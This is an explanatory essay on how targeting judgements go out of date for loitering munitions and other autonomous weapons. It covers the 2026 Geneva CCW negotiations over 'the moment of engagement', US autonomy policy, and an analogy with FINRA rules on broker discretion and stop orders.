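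Mines are also the weapons for which governments have written time limits into law. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, with no more than one in ten failing to do so. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Most states decided this wasn't enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines altogether.

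If a civilian crosses a mined path once every 100 days on average, the chance of at least one crossing within a year is roughly 97%. Limiting the mines to 30 days of activity reduces it to roughly 26%, but few people would accept that risk on a path they used themselves.

### How a sound judgement ages

The same calculation works for the other weapons. Suppose that an officer looks at a target, correctly sees no civilians near it, and launches. Civilians then enter the area at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that at least one has entered after $t$ hours is

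$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The table uses an illustrative rate of 0.5 an hour, or one arrival every two hours.

| Time since anyone could look and cancel | Roughly the case of | Chance that a civilian has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | a drone that has locked on | 0.3% |
| 6 minutes | a long missile flight | 5% |
| 2 hours | a loitering munition without a link | 63% |
| 6 hours | the same munition on a long wait | 95% |

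The officer's judgement was equally sound in every row, and nobody made a mistake. But the facts the officer relied on have probably changed by the time of the two-hour strike.

A live video link lowers the risk because the risk then builds up only from the last time someone looked. If an operator watches throughout, never misses anyone and can turn the weapon away until 10 s before impact, the risk after two hours falls from 63% to 0.14%. No real operator is that reliable, and a link protects only about as well as its worst stretch before impact allows. An operator who notices nine arrivals in ten, and never notices the tenth later, leaves a risk of about 10%. If the operator is perfect but jamming cuts the link for the last ten minutes, the risk is 8%.

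An expiry time works differently. A loitering munition does not usually strike at the end of its wait but whenever its target turns up. Let the target appear at random at a rate $\mu$, and let the weapon give up after a time $W$. Among the strikes that do happen, the share that come after a civilian has entered is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)W}}{1-e^{-\mu W}}$$

With one target an hour on average and the same civilians as before, this gives:

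| Weapon expires after | Chance that it finds a target | Share of strikes after a civilian has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 22% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 18% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 27% |
| 6 hours | almost 100% | 33% |

A short expiry makes each strike safer but wastes most launches. Renewing the authorisation at intervals works better, if someone can do it. Suppose an officer with up-to-date pictures checks the area every 15 minutes for two hours and lets the weapon continue only if no civilian has entered. Out of 100 launches, 63 then end in a strike before any civilian has entered, the same number as with a single two-hour authorisation, while strikes after a civilian has entered fall from 23 to 4. The checks don't reduce the first number because they stop the weapon only when a civilian has already entered.

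The model does not account for people leaving. If each visitor stays for half an hour on average, the chance that someone is there after two hours is 22%, not 63%. The model also ignores the way real arrivals bunch together, at the end of a school day or when rescuers run towards an earlier explosion, so a quiet hour is weak evidence that the next will be quiet. It leaves out the possibility that the officer's first look was wrong, in which case renewing the authorisation using equally poor pictures adds nothing. Nor does it account for the law, under which a civilian nearby does not automatically make an attack unlawful, because lawfulness depends on how the expected harm compares with the military advantage.

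That advantage also weakens with time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the strike. The bus is no longer a lawful target, even though nobody has entered the area. A tank does not change use in this way, so a judgement that it is a lawful target stays valid for longer. The people near it still come and go as they would around the bus, so a judgement about them can go out of date just as quickly.

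### Information that was old before the launch

The model measures time from the last look rather than from the launch. A person can therefore choose the exact moment of a strike and use a missile that arrives in seconds, yet still act on facts that are years out of date.

A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The American military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

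The software's role is disputed. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its product was at fault. Maven reportedly ran an AI model from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, the model had played. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

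Outdated information does harm mostly when there are many targets to check. If, hypothetically, 2% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year and nobody has checked the list for two years, about 40 of every 1,000 entries are wrong. An analyst with an afternoon for each building might find most of these errors, but an analyst with 86 seconds for each probably won't. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as part of an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC's position paper excludes tools that only advise people from its analysis. Under any definition, having a person choose when to strike protects people only if someone has checked the target recently.

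### Cancelling an attack that nobody is watching

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they have aimed it at something other than a military objective, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. The ICRC also regards this duty as customary law, which would bind states that have not joined the treaty.

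Paragraph 2(b) does not specify to whom this must become apparent, although the paragraph before it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The omission hardly matters when a pilot is over the target, because the person who sees the children can also hold back the bomb, but with a Harpy, perhaps nobody sees them.

If the duty falls only on the person who launched the weapon, and only once that person learns something, it will hardly ever arise with a weapon that has no camera. An army could then reduce its legal duties by buying weapons that show their operators less, which can't be what the drafters wanted. If it is enough that anyone in the attacking force knows, a drone crew from another unit that sees the bus arrive may set off the duty, but their knowledge is useless unless they can reach someone who can stop the weapon. Treating the facts as apparent to the weapon itself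 doesn't solve the problem, because a Harpy detects radar signals and has no sensor for a bus. The ICRC also rejects this idea on principle, because it holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and can't hand that judgement to a machine.

Its own answer is to move the burden earlier. Attackers must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves. An attacker also cannot argue that the chosen weapon made a precaution impossible. If another available weapon would have let a person intervene before the strike, the rules may require the attacker to use it. This closes most of the loophole, at least for armies that have a choice of weapons. A force that has only Harpies, or whose communication links the enemy jams every day, can still argue that nothing better was feasible.

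The answer also depends on when an attack begins. Lawyers disagree about this, and so did governments in Geneva in 2026. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because no human can make a legal assessment after that. The 1996 landmine protocol supports this reading, since several of its rules apply from when someone lays the mine. On this reading, the duty to cancel lasts as long as the weapon is active. If the attack began only when the sensor found a target, the duty would last for the few seconds of the dive, and the hours of circling would count as preparation.

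Under the ICRC's reading, whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. In the model, if a civilian turns up every two hours, an officer who sends out an unwatched weapon for six hours can foresee that one will probably come. The officer can meet the standard only by choosing an emptier place or a shorter time.

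### People who surrender or are wounded

The ICRC's strongest objections concern weapons aimed at people. It is unlawful to attack someone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a lawful target can become protected in this way within seconds. A blind interval that is short enough when the target is a tank may therefore be too long when the target is a person.

Surrender has no agreed signal. Some states treat a white flag as an offer to surrender, others as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands moves much like one about to shoulder a weapon. Wounded people may lie unconscious, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get help. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a serious risk of breaking the law, and wants a treaty to ban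 such weapons. It adds that swarms of them could leave no survivors, which might break the old rule against fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

Human soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering, and an artillery shell can't spare anyone who surrenders while it is in the air. A shell fired at a trench may take perhaps half a minute to land, and the law has never forbidden artillery for that reason. The objection to autonomous weapons is that the people they hit may not have been there when anyone made a decision, whereas an artillery crew decides to fire at the people in a particular trench half a minute before the shell lands. An autonomous weapon also doesn't respond to a gesture of surrender that a human would understand at once. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it fails to track surrender, the one reason that has just become decisive.

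The same objection applies to some weapons outside the ICRC's definition. A drone that has locked on to an individual soldier and lost its link will not respond to raised hands either. It flies without the link for 20 seconds, about as long as a shell's flight, but until then its pilot had a working camera and could have seen a surrender.

### Whether the existing law is enough

One side of the debate holds that the existing rules are enough if applied honestly. The ICRC accepts much of this argument. It agrees that the law applies equally to every technology, and that a thorough legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the limits it asks for. It also says that activating a weapon without knowing which other objects might trigger it is already an indiscriminate attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a town to hunt for a type of truck already breaks the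 law, and it is not obvious what a second prohibition would add.

Fixed rules also forbid some attacks that pose little risk to civilians. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would rule out an attack on requisitioned lorries carrying ammunition across an empty desert, where the risk to civilians might be smaller than in a lawful attack on a tank parked in a village. The ICRC would forbid the village attack too, because it also wants such weapons kept away from civilians, but then most of the protection comes from that second restriction and not from the limit on targets.

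Against this, the ICRC points out that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, so states applying them in good faith can reach different conclusions. It also cites the history of mines, which states restricted in 1980, restricted further in 1996 and then mostly agreed to ban. That history is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a landmine can kill civilians decades after a war, while a loitering munition runs out of fuel the same day.

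The case for new law seems strongest on time limits. The duty to take feasible precautions sets none, so of two careful lawyers applying it to the same unwatched munition, one could allow fifteen minutes and the other six hours. The negotiators of 1907 faced the same difficulty with drifting mines and settled on one hour. The ICRC's proposal would limit duration but gives no figure. It would also require, where feasible, supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon, and otherwise a mechanism that destroys or disables it. Article 36 supports limits of this kind but warns against treating such mechanisms as a solution in themselves. The tables support that warning, since nearly a fifth of the strikes still come after a civilian has arrived even when the weapon expires after one hour.

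### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It may still automate other functions, including "timing of when to fire". A rifle sight that only times the shot is therefore not autonomous under American policy.

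The directive also counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on after launch, provided that their users follow certain tactics and procedures. These must make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in the area it covers are the ones the operator selected. For the anti-ship missile in the earlier example, this means firing from closer in or first finding out where the merchant ships are. The directive sets no minimum probability.

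An operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type, such as every tank of a certain model. A Harpy sent after any radar of a given kind would therefore be autonomous under the directive. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the forces receive it, unless one of several exceptions applies, mainly for supervised defensive systems. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive does not cover mines, although they can wait longer than any other weapon before they strike.

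The directive requires testing to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the period and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must stop or ask the operator for further input. This is a sensible rule, close to the renewal scheme in the model. It guards against a weapon operating for longer than the commander planned, but it doesn't limit how long the plan can be. An officer who intends a six-hour wait and gets one has complied, even if six hours is too long.

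The 2023 rules may already have been replaced. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed them as the latest version in March, but on 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

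Congress has meanwhile considered its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the directive's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has never been clearly defined. A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June is meant to define it. Among other things, operators would have to be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Many fire-and-forget missiles offer no way to intervene after launch, so the effect of a final law would depend heavily on which weapons it covers.

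## The 2026 Geneva dispute over "the moment of engagement"

On 31 August and 1 September 2026, governments meeting in Geneva argued over whether a weapon is autonomous if a person chooses its target and the weapon chooses when to strike. They were drafting a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for a possible agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on landmines and other arms. They met as the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopts texts by consensus, so any member can block one. The group's mandate was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument", and it left open whether the instrument would be binding. This was the group's last week under that mandate.

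The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a set of speech-recognition transcripts of what the delegations said. The transcripts are not official records, and individual words may be wrong, as the software often turned "lethal force" into "little force".

### Paragraph 25

The GGE worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. The UN's disarmament office lists seven documents from the final stage, from the rolling text of 18 December 2025 to the final report (UNODA, 2026).

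Paragraph 25 of the draft report that the Chair circulated on 7 July described LAWS as weapons that, together with their technological components, can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Under subparagraph (a), a system still counts as a LAWS if people have only designed or programmed it, or have fixed a set of potential targets or their characteristics. It does not count if the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets".

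The exclusion in the second sentence was fairly new. The Chair had suggested a version of it in March, and it was in the rolling text of 5 June, which became the July draft. Norway called the June description "a marked step back". In earlier rounds, Norway had already conceded that a system must identify, select and engage a target to count as a LAWS, although identification had once been an alternative rather than a requirement. The exclusion narrowed the description further.

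The word "group" took up much of the first morning. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "tanks" counts as a group, the exclusion would remove most of what the preceding sentence covers. The ICRC shared this concern and proposed "group of specific targets". The Chair preferred his 11 August wording, "specific group of targets", because the ICRC's version would treat each member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" pointless.

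### A munition that waits for days

Brazil objected to the exclusion for another reason. Its delegate understood the sentence as a way to exclude fire-and-forget missiles, which operate so briefly that their users have a good idea of the circumstances of the strike. But the same sentence would also exclude a loitering munition that is directed at a specific target and then circles "for hours or even days". By the time it strikes, Brazil argued, the circumstances may have changed so much that it raises practically the same problems as an autonomous weapon, especially if its target is a person. Brazil proposed that the personnel also be required to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

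Ireland's general reason was that the operator's assessment of the target degrades more the longer a system operates and the wider the area it operates in. In the previous section's model of how a judgement becomes outdated, the chance that a civilian has entered the area rises from 0.3% after 20 seconds to 95% after six hours. The July exclusion treated the 20-second and six-hour cases alike because a person had picked the target in both.

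Pakistan's example was a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period, and that selects what to hit and when. Such a weapon is worrying, but it is a poor argument for adding words about timing, because nobody has picked a specific target and the first sentence of subparagraph (a) therefore already covers it. Brazil's example is harder because a person did pick the target and only time has passed.

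That afternoon the Chair put a revised paragraph on the screen. According to the United Nations transcript, he had shortened Brazil's phrase to "and the moment of engagement". He said this addressed "the temporal concern", meaning systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets.

### One condition or two

Turkey's delegate explained the effect of the five added words. Under the July draft, a system fell outside the description if people determined its target. With the addition, people would have to determine both the target and the timing for a system to be excluded. Turkey called this a "stricter and narrower exit door" and warned that loitering munitions, fire-and-forget weapons and systems with "an autonomous engagement window" would all count as LAWS.

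The reasoning is easier to check in symbols. Let $C$ be the uses of a weapon that fit the opening sentence, $T$ the uses in which people determine the specific target, and $M$ those in which they determine the moment. The two drafts then describe these sets as LAWS:

$$L_{\text{July}} = C \setminus T, \qquad L_{\text{August}} = C \setminus (T \cap M)$$

$T \cap M$ is a subset of $T$, so the August wording excludes fewer uses and describes more of them as LAWS. It adds the uses in $C$ and $T$ but outside $M$, where a person authorises a strike on a particular target and the machine chooses the moment.

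Pakistan read the sentence the same way as Turkey and asked the Chair to confirm that reading. Unlike Turkey, it welcomed the result, calling the addition "the most important improvement in this text". Russia was ready to accept the Chair's wording if everyone else did.

Nigeria, which attended as an observer, feared the opposite effect, that the words "could broaden the exclusion" to cover systems that still choose and attack targets by themselves. But the Chair wrote "and", so a system is excluded only if people determine both the target and the moment, and the new words exclude no system that the July draft covered. The objection would have been sound if the Chair had written "or", because determining either one would then have been enough to exclude a system.

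Belgium raised a related concern that any such wording would exclude an autonomous weapon once a person had fixed its target and the timing or circumstances of the strike in advance. This is true, but the July draft excluded the same weapon if a person had fixed the target alone. Belgium's objection is therefore an argument against having any exclusion, and the addition would have narrowed the exclusion.

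The addition could still have done some harm because of the word "group". In Norway's reading of the exclusion, a convoy of tanks on a particular road is a specific group because the tanks are together in one place at one time, but enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield are not, even if someone has named each of them. If being together at one time helps make a group specific, a lawyer could argue that "every tank in this valley between noon and two" is specific too, and a clause about timing might strengthen that argument.

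Bangladesh found a clearer gap. An officer who sets a broad period for the strike might claim to have determined its moment, even though the system applies the release condition and decides when to strike within that period. Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to require a human decision to engage, so that a general authorisation with a time limit would not be enough.

### Weapons whose users cannot name the moment

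Most objections to the addition were practical. Singapore took it to mean that an operator must specify exactly when the weapon will strike, which nobody can do for a missile or torpedo chasing a moving target. India gave cruise missiles and trigger-activated weapons as further examples. China observed that armies had used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their operators could not know the moment of engagement in advance either. The United Kingdom cited mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions.

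The British objection applied only if "engagement" means the weapon meeting its target. If it means launch, the crew of a missile always determines the moment, so the addition changes nothing for any weapon that somebody launches. If it means firing, the gunner determines the moment with a Javelin, but the computer determines it with a computerized rifle sight. Nearly all guided weapons fail the test only if "engagement" means impact and the test requires a person to determine the exact instant.

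A looser test would have met much of Singapore's objection. Suppose a crew can predict a missile's average speed to within 5%. They would know the moment of impact to within half a second for a Javelin that flies for 10 seconds, and to within 20 seconds for an anti-ship missile that flies for 400 seconds. A loitering munition with a six-hour window may strike at any time within it. A tolerance of ten minutes would therefore exclude both missiles from the description and include the munition. South Korea's suggestion of a "general timeframe" was a similar idea, but without a figure it would be open to Bangladesh's objection.

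But a weapon can strike at a predictable time using old information, as one with a time fuse does. A cruise missile that flies for two hours towards a building can arrive almost exactly on schedule, even though its crew last saw the building two hours earlier. A test that concerns only the moment of engagement would not cover either weapon. It would cover a weapon with a sensor that waits for the right vehicle to appear, even though the sensor at least ties the strike to something at the target. Brazil's delegate made a similar point after seeing the Chair's wording, saying that timing mattered, but less than the circumstances of the strike.

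Israel denied that timing belonged in the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, the Israeli delegate argued that the essential question is who determines the target. On this view, a person who determines the target has made the critical judgement, and the timing of the strike only carries it out. This is convincing for a tank that the gunner saw ten seconds ago, but much less so for the bus in the ICRC's example. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, so judging whether it is a target includes judging when to strike it.

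### Circumstances, timing and anticipation

Several delegations tried to keep Brazil's idea by changing the wording. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement", and about a dozen governments supported or accepted this, including Brazil, France, Germany and Ukraine. India asked what the phrase meant and where it came from. Singapore also disliked the verb "determine", because an operator can only set limits and expect certain conditions, not determine the weather or what an enemy will do.

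Singapore therefore proposed that the personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea agreed, but Brazil rejected the change because it thought the revised sentence would again exempt a weapon whose target someone had picked, even if the operators could not predict the circumstances of the strike. Brazil was right, since an officer could meet Singapore's requirement by considering the circumstances for a minute and then sending the munition off for two days. Under China's version, which was weaker still, the moment "may also be taken into account depending on operational context".

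The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Its delegate wanted planners to think about timing without having to know the exact moment, and argued that the legal concept of an attack includes limits in time. Japan preferred this version. The effect of the phrase depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon, which makes an attacker's legal duties last longer. On that reading, anyone who sends out a loitering munition has chosen the timing of the attack, and the American wording adds almost nothing to the July draft. If the attack begins only when the munition dives, the wording covers a munition that waits for hours.

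The table applies each wording to five uses of the weapons discussed in earlier sections. "Yes" means that the weapon counts as a LAWS, and "engagement" means impact.

| Weapon and use | Target only (July) | "Moment of engagement" | "Circumstances of engagement" | "Timing of the attack" | "Anticipated circumstances" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMASH sight, soldier has locked on | No | No | No | No | No |
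| Javelin, locked on to a tank | No | Only if homing counts as selecting | No | No | No |
| Anti-ship missile, sent after one known warship | No | Yes | Perhaps | No | No |
| Loitering munition, sent after one vehicle for six hours | No | Yes | Yes | Depends when the attack begins | No |
| Loitering munition, sent after any radar of one type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rifle sight does not count as a LAWS in any column because it never meets the definition's opening sentence. The soldier selects the target and continues to intervene by holding the trigger. Turkey's argument left out the requirement that a weapon that doesn't qualify for the exclusion must also be able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator to count as a LAWS. A missile that follows a tank its gunner has chosen arguably does not select its target.

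The result for the sight could change if it ranked targets and chose among them after the soldier squeezed the trigger. The exclusion would not apply, because nobody would have determined a specific target. The result would then depend only on whether holding a trigger counts as intervention, which none of these wordings specifies.

Applying "circumstances" to the anti-ship missile gives an uncertain result because the crew may not know which merchant ships are nearby. The delegations' real disagreement was over the munition that waits for one vehicle. The July draft and Singapore's proposal grouped it with the Javelin, while Brazil and Pakistan wanted it grouped with the munition that hunts for any radar.

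### What follows from being inside the description

Several governments thought the dispute over paragraph 25 was excessive. Pakistan pointed out that the paragraph prohibits nothing and imposes no duties. France noted that a weapon outside the description still has to comply with IHL. Norway would have accepted a description that included ships' close-in guns and ordinary fire-and-forget munitions, since the later paragraphs would hardly affect them. It thought governments could more easily narrow a broad description later than widen a narrow one.

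Other governments were considering that a broad description could bring a country's existing arsenal under binding rules if the GGE's elements ever became binding. Czechia asked the group not to include air and missile defences or the systems that protect vehicles against incoming fire, which work under severe time pressure.

India and Singapore proposed to deal with time in paragraph 38 of the draft, which already listed measures for keeping LAWS under control, including limits on the area, duration and scale of an operation. But paragraph 38 applies only to LAWS. If the exclusion takes a loitering munition like the one Brazil described out of that category because a person has named its target, the limits on duration will not apply to it. New Zealand partly saw this problem and asked that the exclusion not imply an exemption from "otherwise relevant safeguards". Without words on time in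 paragraph 25, or a separate rule for excluded weapons, only the general law limits how long such a munition may wait.

### What the Chair put on the record

On the morning of 1 September, the Chair stopped the debate and said he would look again at the British and American versions. He planned to circulate a new text that afternoon and to continue in informal talks in the evening.

On Friday 4 September, a few hours before the GGE adopted its report, he read out the understandings on which it had worked. The United Nations transcript gives three that bear on who chooses the target:

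- The words "is capable of" govern the description, so a system counts for what it can do. Its designers' purpose doesn't matter. China, India and Israel had wanted wording about design, and the GGE did not adopt it.
- A "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation.
- A category or class within which the system picks its own targets falls under the first sentence of subparagraph (a), and the system remains a LAWS.

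None of the Chair's understandings concerned timing. Turkey, which had opposed the addition outright, said it was ready to join the consensus, and the long list of reservations it put on the record did not include timing. "The moment of engagement" therefore very probably did not survive as a strict second condition, because Turkey, India or Israel could have blocked it. A softer phrase like Singapore's is harder to rule out, since these governments would have conceded little by accepting it. If the final test concerns only the target, the munition in Brazil's example is not a LAWS.

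The Chair's explanation of a group closely resembles American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such weapons may time their own fire, so a Geneva text that required people to determine the moment of engagement would have classed some of them as autonomous.

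The first understanding is in some tension with the exclusion, because the opening sentence describes what a weapon can do, whereas the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. A loitering munition that can find its own targets is therefore a LAWS when its crew sends it to attack any radar it finds, and may stop being one the next day when the crew gives it a single vehicle to destroy. This suits IHL, which judges attacks one at a time, but it means an inspector could not tell from the munition alone whether the rules for LAWS apply.

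### How "human" moved away from "control"

Timing came up again in the paragraphs on human control, where the dispute was over word order. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. "Context-appropriate" means the kind and amount of control depend on the situation. The crew of a ship's gun on the open sea might need to do less than a team sending a munition over a town. The draft listed measures to secure such control, starting with a responsible chain of command and a human assessment of the legal obligations.

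By the summer, the phrase was "human judgement and control", and a separate sentence dealt with context. The United States had objected to "context-appropriate" because it was unclear what had to be appropriate to what. It was willing to replace the term with a list of factors for people to consider in good faith: the operational context, human capabilities and limitations, and the weapon's characteristics.

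The United States had a more basic objection to "human control". Its delegate said that the GGE had never agreed on the term, and that neither control nor judgement has independent standing in customary law. Armed forces have also built automated control measures into weapons for decades, and these carry out human judgements. Turkey agreed about customary law. Israel complained that pairing "human judgement" with "control" encourages people to read the phrase as requiring continuous human control while the weapon operates.

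In August the Chair reordered the phrase as "control and human judgement", explaining that some delegations found "human" ambiguous directly before "control". In the new order, "human" modifies only "judgement", so control can come from a timer, a boundary on a map or a release condition. If a munition waits for six hours, one could ask under the old phrase which human was controlling it in the fifth hour, whereas under the new one a government can answer that an officer exercised judgement at launch and the expiry timer has supplied the control since then.

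The change can reasonably be defended. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, the ICRC, which wants binding rules, said that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. An unattended timer can help control those effects if someone has chosen a short enough time and an empty enough place. The United Kingdom likewise said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an army may need. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human.

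To keep a role for people after launch, Ireland proposed that they should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation of the system. Singapore replied that this amounts to constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. That example works for interceptors but proves little about loitering munitions, whose operators may have hours to change their minds. Ireland's proposal also required less than Singapore supposed, since a person can keep the ability to withdraw an authorisation without steering the weapon all the time.

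To balance the new word order, the Chair had written a sentence allowing people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. The United States objected that existing law doesn't require such a specific determination and that making one isn't always possible in practice. New Zealand and the ICRC, by contrast, wanted compliance to continue into the attack itself rather than end with the determination. Under the Chair's wording, an officer who judged a strike lawful would have met the condition even if the situation at the target changed before the weapon engaged.

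The measures in paragraph 38 would have to prevent that, but they are general. The ICRC pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that a user be able to do certain things, such as limit the operation, without requiring the user to do them. The Chair had deleted a reference to limiting the number of engagements, on which there was no consensus. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, responded that a system able to carry out unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable.

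The adopted report included the phrase "control and human judgement". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the committee that prepared the November conference, the Chair presents such control and judgement as a requirement for complying with international law applicable in armed conflict. That qualification follows wording the United States had proposed on 1 September. Austria told the same committee that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been removed, and that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute.

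### The Review Conference

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a treaty and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). He allowed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the two years. A group of seven countries had asked for a faster timetable, with twenty-five days of talks and a draft in 2027. Løvold also cites a resolution that won 163 votes on 29 October as evidence of broad support for international controls.

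The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to the consensus rule and to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already governs these weapons. The seven countries that had pressed for a binding protocol included Brazil, Belgium and Ireland, so governments that had disagreed in August about the wording on timing agreed on wanting a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

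Instead, the 128 parties gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out "an international instrument". The parties will decide whether to make it binding only after the GGE finishes drafting it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Paragraph 25(c) allows the description of LAWS to be changed later, so Brazil can raise the issue of the waiting munition again when the talks resume.

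## Financial orders that are executed later by software

The delegates in Geneva could not agree whether choosing the target is enough when a machine chooses the moment. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the private body that oversees American brokers, addresses much the same question. If a customer tells a broker to sell 500 shares of a named company and leaves only the time and price to the broker, the order is exempt from the rule's requirements for discretionary accounts. If the broker could also choose the shares or the amount, the customer would have to authorise this in writing beforehand, and the firm would have to accept the account, approve each discretionary order promptly and review the account often.

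The exemption normally lasts only until the end of the business day on which the customer gives the order. To extend it, the customer must sign and date a specific written instruction. For institutional accounts, it can last longer if the order is good until cancelled and "not held". "Not held" means the broker may wait for a better price and is not to blame if it never comes. The broker must record any use of this discretion on the order ticket. The current text dates from May 2019.

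### Why the latitude lapses overnight

The time limit took effect on 31 January 2005. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, added it in a package of changes that followed the case of Frank Gruttadauria, a branch manager who had misappropriated about $40 million of customers' money. FINRA's *SEC Approves New Rules and Rule Amendments Concerning Supervision and Supervisory Controls* (2004) justifies the limit on the grounds that investors are better protected if it is clear how long an order stays pending.

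According to the approval order in the Federal Register (2004), some brokers objected that the one-day limit was too restrictive and did not help customers when prices were moving. Others pointed out that they "worked" large institutional orders over several days, and they won the narrow exception for institutions. Brokers also asked whether a customer could sign one standing instruction to cover all future orders. The NASD refused because the exemption had always been limited to a definite amount of a specified security.

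The NASD's reason justifies having a deadline, but not setting it for the same evening. The better argument is that a judgement about a price goes out of date, as one about a target does. If a share typically moves 2% in a day and each day's move is independent of the last, it typically moves about 9% in a month of trading. A customer who wanted to sell at Monday's price may not want to sell at a price 9% lower. A deadline also makes neglect easier to spot. Without one, a broker who forgot the order could always say that the right moment had not yet come.

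Brazil wanted something similar in Geneva for munitions that circle for days over a target a person has picked. Under the brokers' rule, naming the target would be enough for the first day, after which someone would have to approve it again.

### Stop orders and execution algorithms

With a *stop order*, a computer times the trade instead of a broker. An investor who owns shares worth $50 each might place an order to sell if the price falls to $45. Once a trade occurs at $45 or less, the computer sells the investor's shares at whatever price buyers are bidding. If the company publishes bad news overnight and the shares open at $38, the investor gets about $38. A stop-limit order adds a minimum price, but then the shares may not sell at all.

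The investor probably chose $45 because a fall that large would suggest something was wrong with the company. That is usually a fair guess, but the price can also fall because other people's stop orders trigger sales. Suppose there is a cluster of stop orders at every whole dollar from $45 down. If selling one cluster lowers the price by 80 cents, the first sale takes it to $44.20 and the chain ends there. If it lowers the price by $1.20, the first sale takes it to $43.80, which triggers the cluster at $44, which takes it to $42.60, and so on down, even though nobody has changed their mind about the company. The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders in February 2016, though brokers still offer them through their own systems.

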